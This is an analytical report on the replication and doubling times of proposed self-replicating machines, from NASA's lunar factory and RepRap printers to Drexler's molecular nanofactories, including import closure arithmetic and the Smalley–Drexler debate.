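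Evolution does not set a maximum speed for machines, because it favours organisms that survive hunger, cold and predators, and these organisms spend much of their energy staying alive instead of growing. Freitas and Merkle think atom-scale machines could be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size but would use more power per kilogram. Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed, but the biological evidence does not support a bound in either direction. Machines might replicate faster than any organism of their size, or the need for metals and chips might keep them much slower.

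## Engineering designs for self-replicating machines

Engineers have designed several self-replicating factories, most of them for the Moon. The designs' stated replication times are usually between two months and two years, but few of those times were calculated. Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials.

### Von Neumann's machine

John von Neumann worked out how a machine could be organised to build a copy of itself. One objection was that the machine would have to carry a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. His solution has four parts, as Freitas and Merkle set it out:

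- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose blueprints it receives
- a copier, B, which duplicates blueprints
- a controller, C, which switches the constructor and the copier on in turn
- the blueprints for A, B and C

The constructor first builds a new A, B and C. The copier then duplicates the blueprints, and the new machine receives the duplicate. The blueprints don't have to describe themselves, because the copier reproduces them without interpreting them, much as a photocopier does.

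In von Neumann's kinematic model, a self-replicating machine moves through a "sea" of loose parts. *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory* (Freitas and Zachary, 1981) describes how the machine picks up a part, checks whether its instructions call for it, and throws it back if they don't. Once it has joined the parts into a new machine, it copies its instruction tape into that machine and switches it on.

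The model shows that self-replication is logically possible, but not how long it would take. Freitas and Merkle note that von Neumann left out forces and fuel. He also assumed that the machine would be supplied with parts. Freitas and Merkle quote Edward Moore, who wrote in 1956 that the machine would be useful only as a demonstration. Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would take its materials from air, water and soil and its energy from sunlight. Most later designs have the same aim.

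### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while a self-replicating factory that started at the same weight would need less than 20.

The first figure implies that the original machinery makes 167 tonnes of cells a year. If the machinery instead doubled once a year for 12 years, the resulting 4,096 factories could finish the job in another year and a half. The total would stay under 20 years even if each doubling took about a year and a half. The comparison shows how much doubling speeds up the work, but it assumes the replication time rather than estimating it.

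The next summer, NASA brought together 65 scientists, engineers and others for a ten-week study of automation in space. Four of them worked on self-replication, and the results appeared in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). One of the team's designs starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a circular factory 120 metres across. The factory takes in only lunar soil and sunlight.

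| Subsystem | Task | Mass (tonnes) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Guiding the robots | 1 | Not given |
| Paving robots | Melting soil into a basalt floor | 12 | Up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | Digging and hauling soil | 4.4 | Up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | Extracting elements with acid | 15–76 | 0.4–11 MW |
| Fabrication | Casting and laser-cutting parts | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 kW |
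| Assembly, storage and transport | Putting machines together and repairing them | 6–7 | 56–76 kW |
| Central computer | Control | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar canopy | Supplying electricity | 22 | – |
| **Total** | | **63–146** | **0.5–11.5 MW** |

The team aimed for complete closure, meaning that the factory would supply all its own materials, parts and energy. To achieve this, they eliminated many rare elements from the design and included a plant for making computer chips.

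### Whether one year was a result

The one-year replication time was a design target, which Freitas and Gilbreath call a "strawman" figure and Freitas and Zachary call a trial value. The team chose a factory mass of 100 tonnes partly because rockets could plausibly land that much and partly because some equipment would not work well at a smaller size. It then estimated how much machinery the factory would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year.

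The resulting range of 63 to 146 tonnes is the closest thing to a test of the target. A factory that needs 63 tonnes of machinery to make 100 tonnes a year can produce its own weight in seven and a half months, while one that needs 146 tonnes takes 17 and a half months. The study therefore supports a replication time of about a year, provided that its estimates of what each machine can produce, which Freitas and Gilbreath describe as crude, are right.

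Both ends of the range look too low. The lower total includes 137 kg for the whole fabrication sector, but Freitas and Merkle cite an appendix to the study that puts the chip plant alone at 7 tonnes. The upper total includes the same 22-tonne canopy as the lower one, although the factory would need 24 times as much power. With 15%-efficient solar cells, a canopy over the whole factory would supply about 2.3 MW in full sunlight, which is enough for the team's nominal 1.7 MW but only a fifth of the upper estimate. A canopy five times as large would raise the upper total to about 230 tonnes and the time to more than two years.

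A recent estimate for a simpler product also suggests that NASA's lower power figure is optimistic. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of living off local resources in space, cites a model in which making 100 tonnes of liquid oxygen a year from lunar soil takes 0.28 MW. NASA's lower figure for making 100 tonnes of finished machinery is less than twice that.

In Freitas and Gilbreath's growth table, the number of factories doubles every working year. The table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. Unpacking the first factory takes another two calendar years before the doubling begins.

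Cooperation between factories would shorten the doubling time. If all the existing factories work on each new one, the second takes a working year, the third half a year and the fourth a third of a year. Their number then doubles every 8.3 working months (about 17 calendar months), as it would with continuous reinvestment. After ten working years there would be 12,367 factories instead of 512.

Neither calculation subtracts factories that wear out. Factories could also run out of space, because one surrounded by its own copies has nowhere to expand and must bring in soil past its neighbours. The study suggests leaving transport routes open between factories.

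Freitas had earlier designed a self-replicating space probe, which Freitas and Merkle list at 443 tonnes with a replication time of 54 years. The probe weighs 4.4 times as much as the lunar seed but takes 54 times as long to replicate. Under the quarter-power rule for organisms, the extra weight would lengthen the replication time by less than 50%, so most of the difference must come from other assumptions.

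### Importing the difficult parts

Other designers gave up complete closure to start smaller. The Space Studies Institute, founded by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, held workshops between 1978 and 1980 on lunar factories that would make their own heavy, repetitive parts and import light, complicated ones from Earth. People on Earth would control many of the machines by radio, and human repairers would work on site.

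Freitas and Merkle report that the workshops arrived at designs for factories of 15 to 107 tonnes that doubled every 90 days, but they don't show how the 90 days was derived. O'Neill gave the shorter figure of two months in 1990. He proposed a seed of less than 50 tonnes that, after seven doublings, could turn 100,000 tonnes of lunar material a year into structures in space. Seven doublings multiply the seed by 128, so each seed's worth of machinery would have to process about 780 tonnes a year, or its own weight every three to four weeks.

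That leaves some room for a two-month doubling time, but beams and panels are easier to make than machine tools. O'Neill's own schedule was also slower. He allowed two to five years for the seven doublings between the first pilot plants and full production, an average of about three and a half to nine months per doubling.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a lunar industry that gradually reduces its imports. The first landing brings 7.7 tonnes of equipment, including eight 3D printers, five small excavators and three robots controlled from Earth. This equipment uses 64 kW and turns about 20 kg of lunar soil an hour into 4 kg of parts. The second generation of machines is 2.5 times as heavy because the first can make only poor alloys. Later generations improve, and the share of electronics made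 on the Moon rises from 90% in the third generation to 100% in the sixth.

In the fastest version of the design by Metzger and colleagues, 41 tonnes of imports lead to an industry of 40,000 tonnes in about 12 years, so the industry doubles roughly once a year. This assumes two years between generations, which depends on printers that make 0.5 kg of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At those speeds, the team found, a generation could need as long as ten years to build the next.

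Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each printer also has to be copied. Even if nothing else had to be built, the industry could not replicate faster than a printer can print its own weight. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time would take about six months to do this. The paper gives three months, which doesn't match its own numbers. Casting parts in printed moulds would be much faster, and Metzger and colleagues think it could raise output to 1 kg an hour.

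They also point out that in a slower version of their plan, the industry stays near 100 tonnes, the mass of NASA's seed, until it can make everything for itself. This match is weak evidence for the figure, because NASA's 100 tonnes was a trial value.

Conventional factory machines are much faster than 3D printers. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a 25-tonne machine that makes its own weight in steel pipe in two days. Machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days to make their own weight. A piece of metal typically passes through about five machines, so their times add up. If each machine takes four days to process its own weight, the five would need 20 days to make their combined weight. This estimate covers only shaping and assembly, and including mines, smelters and power plants would lengthen it.

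### Machines for the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-replicating system on Earth. Small robots, which they called auxons, would run on ceramic tracks between solar panels, dig up desert soil and carry it to electric furnaces. Reactions with carbon and silicon at up to 2,300 °C would separate the soil's ten most common elements, and other robots would turn these into more panels, tracks and robots.

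Freitas and Merkle give a doubling time of three to six months. Lackner and Wendt used only common elements because extracting rarer ones would mean heating much more soil, and using that extra energy would slow growth.

Energy payback time is one way to check the range. To double in six months, the panels, robots, tracks and furnaces together would have to repay the energy used to build them in less than nine months. To double in three months, they would have to repay it in just over four. Fraunhofer estimates that a rooftop solar system in India repays its energy in about five months, not counting robots or furnaces. Doubling in six months might therefore be possible in a sunny desert, but doubling in three would require lighter panels than today's.

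In *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article based on interviews with the two physicists, Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. If the colony doubled every six months, it would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres in that time, and would need 32 doublings, or 16 years, to cover North America.

Lackner and Wendt showed that the chemistry could recycle its own reagents, but they did not design the robots or list their materials. Their doubling time is therefore an estimate for a system whose most complicated parts have no design.

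### Simpler machines

Another approach is to design machines that are easier to copy. *Self-replicating robots for lunar development* (Chirikjian, Zhou and Suthakorn, 2002) considers whether a robotic factory could be light enough to send to the Moon and still replicate there. The robots would use parts cast in moulds, since castings can be used to make new moulds. Freitas and Merkle contrast this with making parts by laser, which would require the factory to make lasers too.

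Chirikjian's follow-up study for NASA, completed in 2004, starts with 5 to 10 tonnes of equipment: two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would use it to build a full factory covering about a square kilometre. Relays and vacuum tubes would replace computer chips, which would make the electronics bulky but much easier to manufacture. Freitas and Merkle's account of the study includes no replication time.

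Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, also prefers simple parts made from common lunar minerals. His 2021 lecture, *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, describes a 10-tonne factory that would have more than 1.5 million descendants within 13 generations. The number is right if each factory makes two copies per generation, since 3 to the power of 13 is about 1.6 million. But 13 generations could take a year or a century, depending on how long a factory needs to make its copies.

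Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes powering such a factory by nuclear fission, with fuel from the Moon. A reactor would run through the lunar night, so the factory could complete a working year in one calendar year instead of two. NASA's team had rejected nuclear power for its other lunar design because a plant would be too heavy and too difficult to copy. Ellery also concludes that the factory would need some material from asteroids to make all of its own parts.

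The table compares the designs that specify a speed.

| Design | Starting mass | Power | What comes from outside | Replication or doubling time | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1.7 MW | Soil and sunlight | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | Target, with a rough check on mass |
| Space Studies Institute workshops | 15–107 tonnes | Not given | Light, complicated parts and human repairers | 90 days | Not given |
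| O'Neill's 1990 plan | Under 50 tonnes | Not given | Light, complicated parts | As short as 2 months | Not given |
| Lackner and Wendt's auxons | About 20 kg per robot | Solar | Soil, air and sunlight | 3–6 months | Rough calculation, without a robot design |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first | 64 kW at first | Electronics and robots at first, later nothing | About 1 year | Assumed 2-year generations and printer speed |

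These times are similar to the estimates for whole economies but add little independent support for them, because the designers mostly chose a speed or calculated it from machine outputs they had also assumed.

### What engineers have built

NASA's team planned a programme of four demonstrations, which NASA never funded. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from prepared parts, and the copy then does the same. In the second, the robot also makes useful products. In the third, it makes its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth it starts from soil or ore.

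Working machines have achieved parts of the first and third stages. Chirikjian's group built robots that assemble working copies of themselves from modules that people had already put together. This resembles von Neumann's sea of parts, but with only a few large, complicated pieces. The group also built simple circuits that a robot could copy using transistors mounted in LEGO blocks. The Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* quotes a 2004 report that found only two earlier nontrivial physical demonstrations.

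RepRap is a project to develop 3D printers that anyone can copy. Its printers make many of their own plastic parts from raw plastic, but people assemble them and supply the motors and electronics. *Doubling time*, a page on the project's wiki, describes a scenario in which each owner spends a week building a printer, then prints two more sets of parts and passes them on. If that took a month, 33 doublings would supply everyone on Earth in less than three years. According to the page, some people prefer to call this "exponential assembly", because the printers cannot copy themselves without help.

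Ellery's *Progress Towards a Lunar Self-Replicating Machine* (2015) presents several prototypes of an electric motor intended for 3D printing. His *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that a printer able to make its own motors and control electronics would show that a universal constructor is possible. Such a printer would still need a supply of refined materials.

Industrial robots have also helped make other robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that Japan's Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where 100 people would supervise robots building other robots. The company expected yearly output to grow from $70 million to $300 million in five years, a doubling time of about two and a half years. But the plant could buy its steel, chips and machine tools from the rest of the economy.

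Some recent designs don't attempt replication. *Mars Seed* (2026) describes a 20-tonne plant that would use microbes and 40 kW of power to turn Martian air, ice and soil into 870 square metres of living quarters in about four years.

### What the designs leave uncosted

The cost estimates mostly cover transport. Ellery's $7.5 billion is the price of launching the first factory. Metzger and colleagues estimate that launching equipment into Earth orbit for a 12-tonne landing would cost about $0.5 billion, excluding the costs of developing the technology and controlling it from Earth. Lackner and Wendt guessed that development would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use to an investor.

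Human labour also affects how fast the machines can multiply. If people have to operate them remotely, the number of operators must double whenever the number of machines does. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to become autonomous before this gets too expensive.

Assembly is another weak point, since most of the calculations concern how fast machines can make parts. Metzger and colleagues found that if robots took three times as long to assemble the parts, either the mass of equipment landed on the Moon would have to rise from 41 tonnes to 83, or the build-up would take another six to eight years.

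A lack of minor supplies can also delay a large factory. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns against leaving out pure reagents, electrodes, controlled atmospheres for furnaces, and reference samples for testing materials. These weigh little compared with mining robots or solar panels, but a chemical plant cannot run without them.

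## Parts that must be imported

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it supplies itself. A lunar factory with 96% closure by mass needs 4 kg from Earth for every 100 kg of new machinery, which is 25 times less freight than shipping all of it. But unless closure is complete, the factory cannot keep growing faster than its imports from Earth do.

### Kinds of closure

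Freitas and Zachary distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. Matter closure means that the system produces all the materials and parts it needs. A factory that extracts all its own silicon, for example, may still be unable to make a chip. Energy closure means that the system generates all the power it uses, and information closure means that it controls the work without outside help.

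A system can have one kind of closure and lack the others. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposed 300–400 kg lunar rover that would make solar cells from soil. It would use about 300 watt-hours to make 25 watts of cells, which would repay that energy in 12 hours of sunlight. But the rover could not make another rover, so the 12 hours is not a replication time.

Information can be an import too. In an example from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, each robot needs half an hour of a human operator's time a day, so 1,000 operators working eight hours a day could support 16,000 robots. If each robot needed five minutes, they could support 96,000, but the fleet would still stop growing at that size. The same arithmetic gives Binder's 20-fold limit on growth when people must do one task in 20, with human labour as the import.

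A factory that can make every kind of part may still not make enough of each. Suppose a factory has a machine that grinds bearings, and a copy of the factory needs 1,500 bearings. If the machine wears out after making 1,000 and the factory cannot replace it, the factory has qualitative closure but not quantitative closure. If the factory can make all 1,500 but takes three years, it lacks what Freitas and Zachary call throughput closure for any replication time under three years.

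Adding a machine to make a missing part can create more missing parts, because the new machine has parts of its own. The list of parts stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds and each requires 0.8 new ones, the list grows to 5,000. At 0.95 it grows to 20,000, and at 1 it grows without limit. Freitas and Merkle compare the design work to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, since every correction changes the count.

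### Mass, part count and value

The RepRap 3D printer shows how much closure depends on the unit of measurement. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the printer makes 13% of its own parts, or 48% excluding nuts, bolts and washers. The printer's second version weighs 7 kg, contains 1,110 millilitres of printed plastic and costs €350 in materials. From these figures, the printed share can be roughly estimated by mass and by cost, assuming solid parts and an illustrative plastic price of €25 per kilogram.

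| Unit of measurement | Share the printer makes |
|---|---|
| Parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| All parts | 13% |
| Mass | 16–20% |
| Cost of materials | 8–10% |

The printed brackets are numerous but light and cheap, while the motors, steel rods and electronics make up most of the weight and cost. The most useful measure for growth is whichever one limits imports, which is mass for a Moon base that pays for freight by the kilogram and usually value for a firm on Earth.

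Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, estimated that design changes could let the RepRap 3D printer make 67% of its own parts by count, up from 48%, excluding fasteners. Three more print heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could raise the share to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cables, a heating element and some electronics. RepRap's website later put the share at 70%, with chips still bought from outside.

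### How limited imports slow growth

If a system makes a fraction c of its own mass, each tonne of new machinery needs 1 − c tonnes of imports. If it can import at most I tonnes a year, it can add at most I/(1 − c) tonnes a year, however productive its machines are. Growth is exponential until the system reaches that limit and linear afterwards.

A 100-tonne seed with 96% closure must import 4% of the mass it adds. If it can import 400 tonnes a year, it can add at most 400/0.04 = 10,000 tonnes a year. If it starts out doubling every year, a continuous growth rate of 0.693 per year, it reaches that limit at 10,000/0.693, or about 14,400 tonnes, after just over seven doublings. Growth is then linear, so the next three doublings take 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years.

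| Closure by mass | Most it can add in a year | Doublings before growth turns linear | Mass after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 tonnes | 5.9 | 62,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 10,000 tonnes | 7.2 | 143,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 40,000 tonnes | 9.2 | 491,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 400,000 tonnes | 12.5 | 3.6 million tonnes |
| 100% | No limit from imports | – | 105 million tonnes |

Either cutting the import share tenfold or importing ten times as much allows only 3.3 more doublings. If imports grow by 10% a year, the system eventually grows at the same rate, doubling about every seven years.

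These figures leave out wear. If 5% of the machinery wears out each year and replacements need the same share of imports, the system with 96% closure stops growing at 200,000 tonnes, because replacements then use up all 400 tonnes of imports. Recycling the imported parts would raise this limit.

A single percentage can also obscure which part limits growth. A factory that makes 99% of its own mass can still depend on imports for the last 1%, since extra steel cannot replace a missing sensor. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* therefore requires that local production plus imports cover both wear and growth for each type of equipment separately.

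### What NASA's closure analysis found

The report of NASA's 1980 study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposes a procedure for finding and filling gaps in closure. The numerical analysis in the 1981 follow-up by Freitas and Zachary covers only chemical elements. For each element, it calculates how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to make 1 kg of itself:

R = O/(E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil's mass, and E is the fraction that processing recovers, assumed to be 0.93. If an element makes up 1% of the factory but only 0.1% of the soil, R is about 11. Since the same soil can supply several elements, the factory needs to process only enough for the element with the highest R.

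| Assumed composition of the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kg of factory at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Simplified mix of US materials, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

Simplifying the design greatly reduces the amount of soil a factory must process. To make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, NASA's design would have to process 4,500 tonnes of soil, compared with almost 300,000 for a factory with the material mix of US industry. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* applies the same principle by favouring recycled reagents and materials with several uses.

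All three compositions reach more than 90% closure with only 2–14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Freitas and Zachary conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest. This makes sense for a factory with a fixed final size, but less sense for one that must keep doubling. If imports are limited, raising closure from 90% to 99% multiplies the possible yearly growth by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90%.

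The analysis also does not establish whether the factory could make working parts from those elements. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

### Closure in other designs

Space designers often call imported parts "vitamins", because people can't make vitamin C and must get it from food. Several studies from the 1970s found that lunar industry could supply 90–96% of its own needs, but Freitas and Merkle point out that those studies considered factories that did not copy themselves.

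*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a small spacecraft that would make about 47 kg of each copy from asteroid material and take the other 23 kg from storage, which is 67% closure. The stored parts include computers, solar cells and wiring. Parts for ten copies would weigh 230 kg, more than three times as much as the probe, and copying would stop when they ran out.

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes robots made of 95–99% local material. One spacecraft would bring enough imported parts, or "vitamins", for 3,000 of them. The paper describes the robots as having 100% closure until these supplies run out, but by the definition used here their closure is 95–99%. If the robots doubled steadily from one, they would use up the store after eleven or twelve doublings, and growth would stop rather than become linear as it would with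 yearly deliveries.

In the lunar plan by Metzger and colleagues, electronics account for about 390 kg of the first 7.7 tonnes of equipment. An industry that made everything else would have 95% closure. At 40,000 tonnes and doubling every year, it would need to import about 1,400 tonnes of electronics a year, but the whole plan allows for only 41 tonnes of imports. Metzger and colleagues therefore want chips to be made on the Moon eventually.

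### Why chips, bearings, motors and reagents are hard to replace

Chips are the most common import because they weigh little but need heavy equipment to make. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine weighing several tons would make its own weight in chips in 24 days, at one chip a minute. This would require each chip to weigh several ounces. If a chip weighed 1 gram, a 3-tonne machine would need almost six years.

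Bearings and precision instruments are also light, but making them takes accurate grinding and measuring equipment that has few other uses in a small factory. Motors combine magnetic metal, insulated wire and bearings, so a machine that prints one material cannot make a whole motor. In the near-term probe design, the mechanical parts of the actuators would be made in space, but the wiring and circuits would come from Earth.

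Reagents are chemicals used in processing, and some contain elements that are scarce at the site. A factory loses some of its reagents even when it isn't growing. If it recovers 95% of a reagent in each cycle, 60% remains after ten cycles, compared with 90% if it recovers 99%.

The choice between importing a part and importing the plant to make it depends on how many parts the system will need. The 7-tonne chip plant in NASA's study weighs as much as the electronics in 18 of Metzger's first equipment sets. By mass alone, importing electronics is better for the first four doublings, and after that importing the plant starts to look better. If the plant weighed 1,000 times as much, this switch would happen ten doublings later. The comparison is biased towards the plant because it leaves out the plant's own supplies and counts all electronics as chips.

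*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* includes supplies and power in a similar calculation for a general manufacturing plant. The plant in its example needs 100 tonnes of processing equipment and 23 tonnes of power and cooling equipment to make 100 tonnes of goods a year. Over ten years, imports fall from 1,000 tonnes to 284 if the plant reaches full output immediately, or to 419 if that takes three years. If the plant made less than about 17 tonnes a year, importing the goods would take less freight. These inputs are assumptions, so the example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show whether local production would reduce imports for any real product.

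Making chips locally would require construction equipment as well as a chip plant. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of it, ten times the mass of their first landing, partly to build dust-free laboratories for electronics. They would import the chips used in the first chipmaking machines and accept that these machines would make less advanced chips at first.

### Countries and firms on Earth

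On Earth, a system with low closure can grow quickly because its builders can buy the parts it doesn't make. Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of RepRap printers and machines derived from them rose from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling every three months. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (2023) notes that a RepRap can make all its custom parts. The other parts are standard goods, and a few thousand printers used a negligible share of the world's motors and steel rods.

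A fast-growing region could do the same until its purchases became large relative to world production. Suppose a region starts with 0.1% of the world's capital, or $450 billion using *GATE*'s figures. Its capital doubles every year, and it buys a fifth of its new capital from abroad. At first it imports capital goods at a rate of about $62 billion a year, while the world invests roughly $30 trillion. If world investment stays the same, the region's imports reach a tenth of that investment after five and a half years, when its capital is still less than 5% of the world's present stock. After nine years, its imports equal all of world investment.

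A shortage of one product, such as precision gears for robots, could slow the region's growth earlier. The region could respond by making more of its own capital goods, but its growth would then depend on how quickly it could build the industries to make them.

Firms have tried to avoid depending on imported parts. According to Freitas and Merkle, Ford's River Rouge complex made nearly all the parts of its cars, using iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations. This closure covered the car, but doubling the complex would also have required more furnaces, presses and machine tools.

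Freitas and Merkle also quote an argument that full closure must be possible because American factories can together make more factories. The argument is more convincing for the whole world than for the United States, which now buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The world economy has made all its own equipment, although people still supply much of the labour and control.

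The world has no outside supplier of chips or machine tools. The balanced-growth equation behind Binder's estimates has no term for imports either, so every industry must get its inputs from other industries in the table. The estimated doubling time of about a year therefore accounts for making the parts that a fast-growing region could buy from abroad.

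## Molecular manufacturing

Smaller machines tend to produce their own weight in products faster, and molecular manufacturing would take this trend close to its limit. Its machines would build products by precisely positioning reactive molecules so that each one bonds where the design requires. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the proposal, estimated that such machines could copy themselves in 15 minutes to a few hours.

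The idea of molecular manufacturing goes back to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He proposed a machine shop that would build a quarter-size copy of itself, which would build a still smaller one, and so on down to the scale of atoms. As Freitas and Merkle recount, he noted that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2% of the material in one full-sized lathe.

### Drexler's first estimate

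In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler estimated how long a machine would take to copy itself by dividing the number of atoms it contains by the number it could place each second. The machine has a stubby robot arm about 100 atoms long, a reader that follows instructions coded on a molecular tape, and conveyors that bring in molecules.

Drexler assumed that a molecular arm could handle a million atoms per second, partly because fast enzymes process almost that many molecules per second. The arm would also be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth about 50 million times as often. At that scale, a million movements per second is like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

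The arm would contain about a million atoms and a simple computer about 100 million. Drexler put the whole machine at less than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. He also ignored the work of every arm but one:

1,000,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into 68 billion. If the machines were made of carbon, they would together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, but at the same doubling rate they would weigh more than a tonne after 18 hours.

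A smaller machine takes less time to copy itself. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that a basic machine with two arms would need at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. If each atom instead took ten movements to place, Drexler's original machine would need 2.8 hours to copy itself.

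### From floating machines to desktop factories

Drexler's early replicators would float in a liquid that supplied their fuel and raw materials. Freitas and Merkle describe one version that builds its copy in a vacuum inside itself and then releases it.

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) concentrates on a desktop factory. Each device inside it would do one specialised job on parts moving along a conveyor. No device could copy itself, but together they could make every device in the factory. Drexler later stressed that these factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix also emphasised the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic self-replicating machines.

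A single arm would be too slow to make large objects. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper by Phoenix, a device placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build one gram. A nanofactory would therefore use huge numbers of arms and combine their output in stages, a method called convergent assembly. Small machines join molecules into blocks, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on. If every stage combined 1,000 pieces, ten stages would be enough to get from molecules to a car.

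The extra stages need not take long. In Ralph Merkle's version, described by Freitas and Merkle, each stage doubles the size of the product, so it grows from a nanometre to a metre in about 30 stages. The last stage takes about 100 seconds. If each stage takes twice as long as the one before it, a part passes through all 30 in less than 200 seconds.

Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of products in about an hour. It could therefore copy itself in about that time if it could make all its own parts. Freitas cites *Nanosystems* for a figure of 1,000 seconds for a system to make its own mass, while Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists the book's claim that production systems could double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours).

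The one-hour figure doesn't depend much on how fast the arms move. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so assembling a kilogram in an hour takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, each placing a million atoms a second. If each arm contained 35 million atoms, half as many as Freitas's two-armed machine, the arms would weigh about 10 grams in total, or 1% of the factory. If they worked 100 times more slowly, the factory would need 100 times as many, weighing about a kilogram. It would then weigh twice as much and take two hours to copy itself.

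### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In 2001 he argued that a machine could not control a chemical reaction atom by atom because it would need about ten manipulators around the reaction, and they would not fit (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that atoms would stick to the manipulators instead of detaching (the "sticky fingers" problem).

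Drexler replied that he had never proposed holding each atom separately. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the four letters in which the two men debated this point.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, but pointed out that the known ones need water. Living things cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals, so a machine that relied on enzymes could not make them either. He asked what chemistry a machine that worked without water would use.

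Drexler replied that conveyors and positioning devices, rather than random motion in water, would bring molecules together. Controlling the molecules' positions would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that might react wrongly. He expected reliable reactions at about a million per second.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

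Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley attacked a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's argument about the list of reactions is harder to dismiss, and only experiments can settle it. It concerns feasibility more than speed. If the reactions on the list could make every part of the factory, his objection would give no reason to expect replication to take longer than an hour. A factory that could not make a few of its own parts could still make useful products, but it would have to import those parts to copy itself.

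### Vibration, friction and errors

The physicist Richard Jones is concerned instead that Drexler's designs shrink ordinary mechanical engineering to a scale where matter behaves differently. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he argues that, especially for machines that work at ordinary temperatures, supporters seriously underestimate the constant shaking of small objects by surrounding molecules (Brownian motion) and the strong attraction between surfaces.

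Drexler calculated that heat would move the tip of an arm by less than the width of an atom. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones replies that keeping the movement this small is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the rest of the machine and its mounting would also shake. He wants simulations of whole mechanisms at realistic temperatures.

Jones also questions whether the parts would keep their shape, since the surface of a very small diamond sphere can turn into graphite. A contributor to the online discussion *the hard limits of hard nanotech* replies that adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its surface, is stable enough to melt and recrystallise, and that microscopes already position tips with atomic precision at room temperature. Both replies are fair, but neither example involves a mechanism with thousands of moving parts.

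In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) call several of Jones's points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration, which wants to build such machines, includes his concerns in a list of technical challenges that it describes as almost certainly incomplete.

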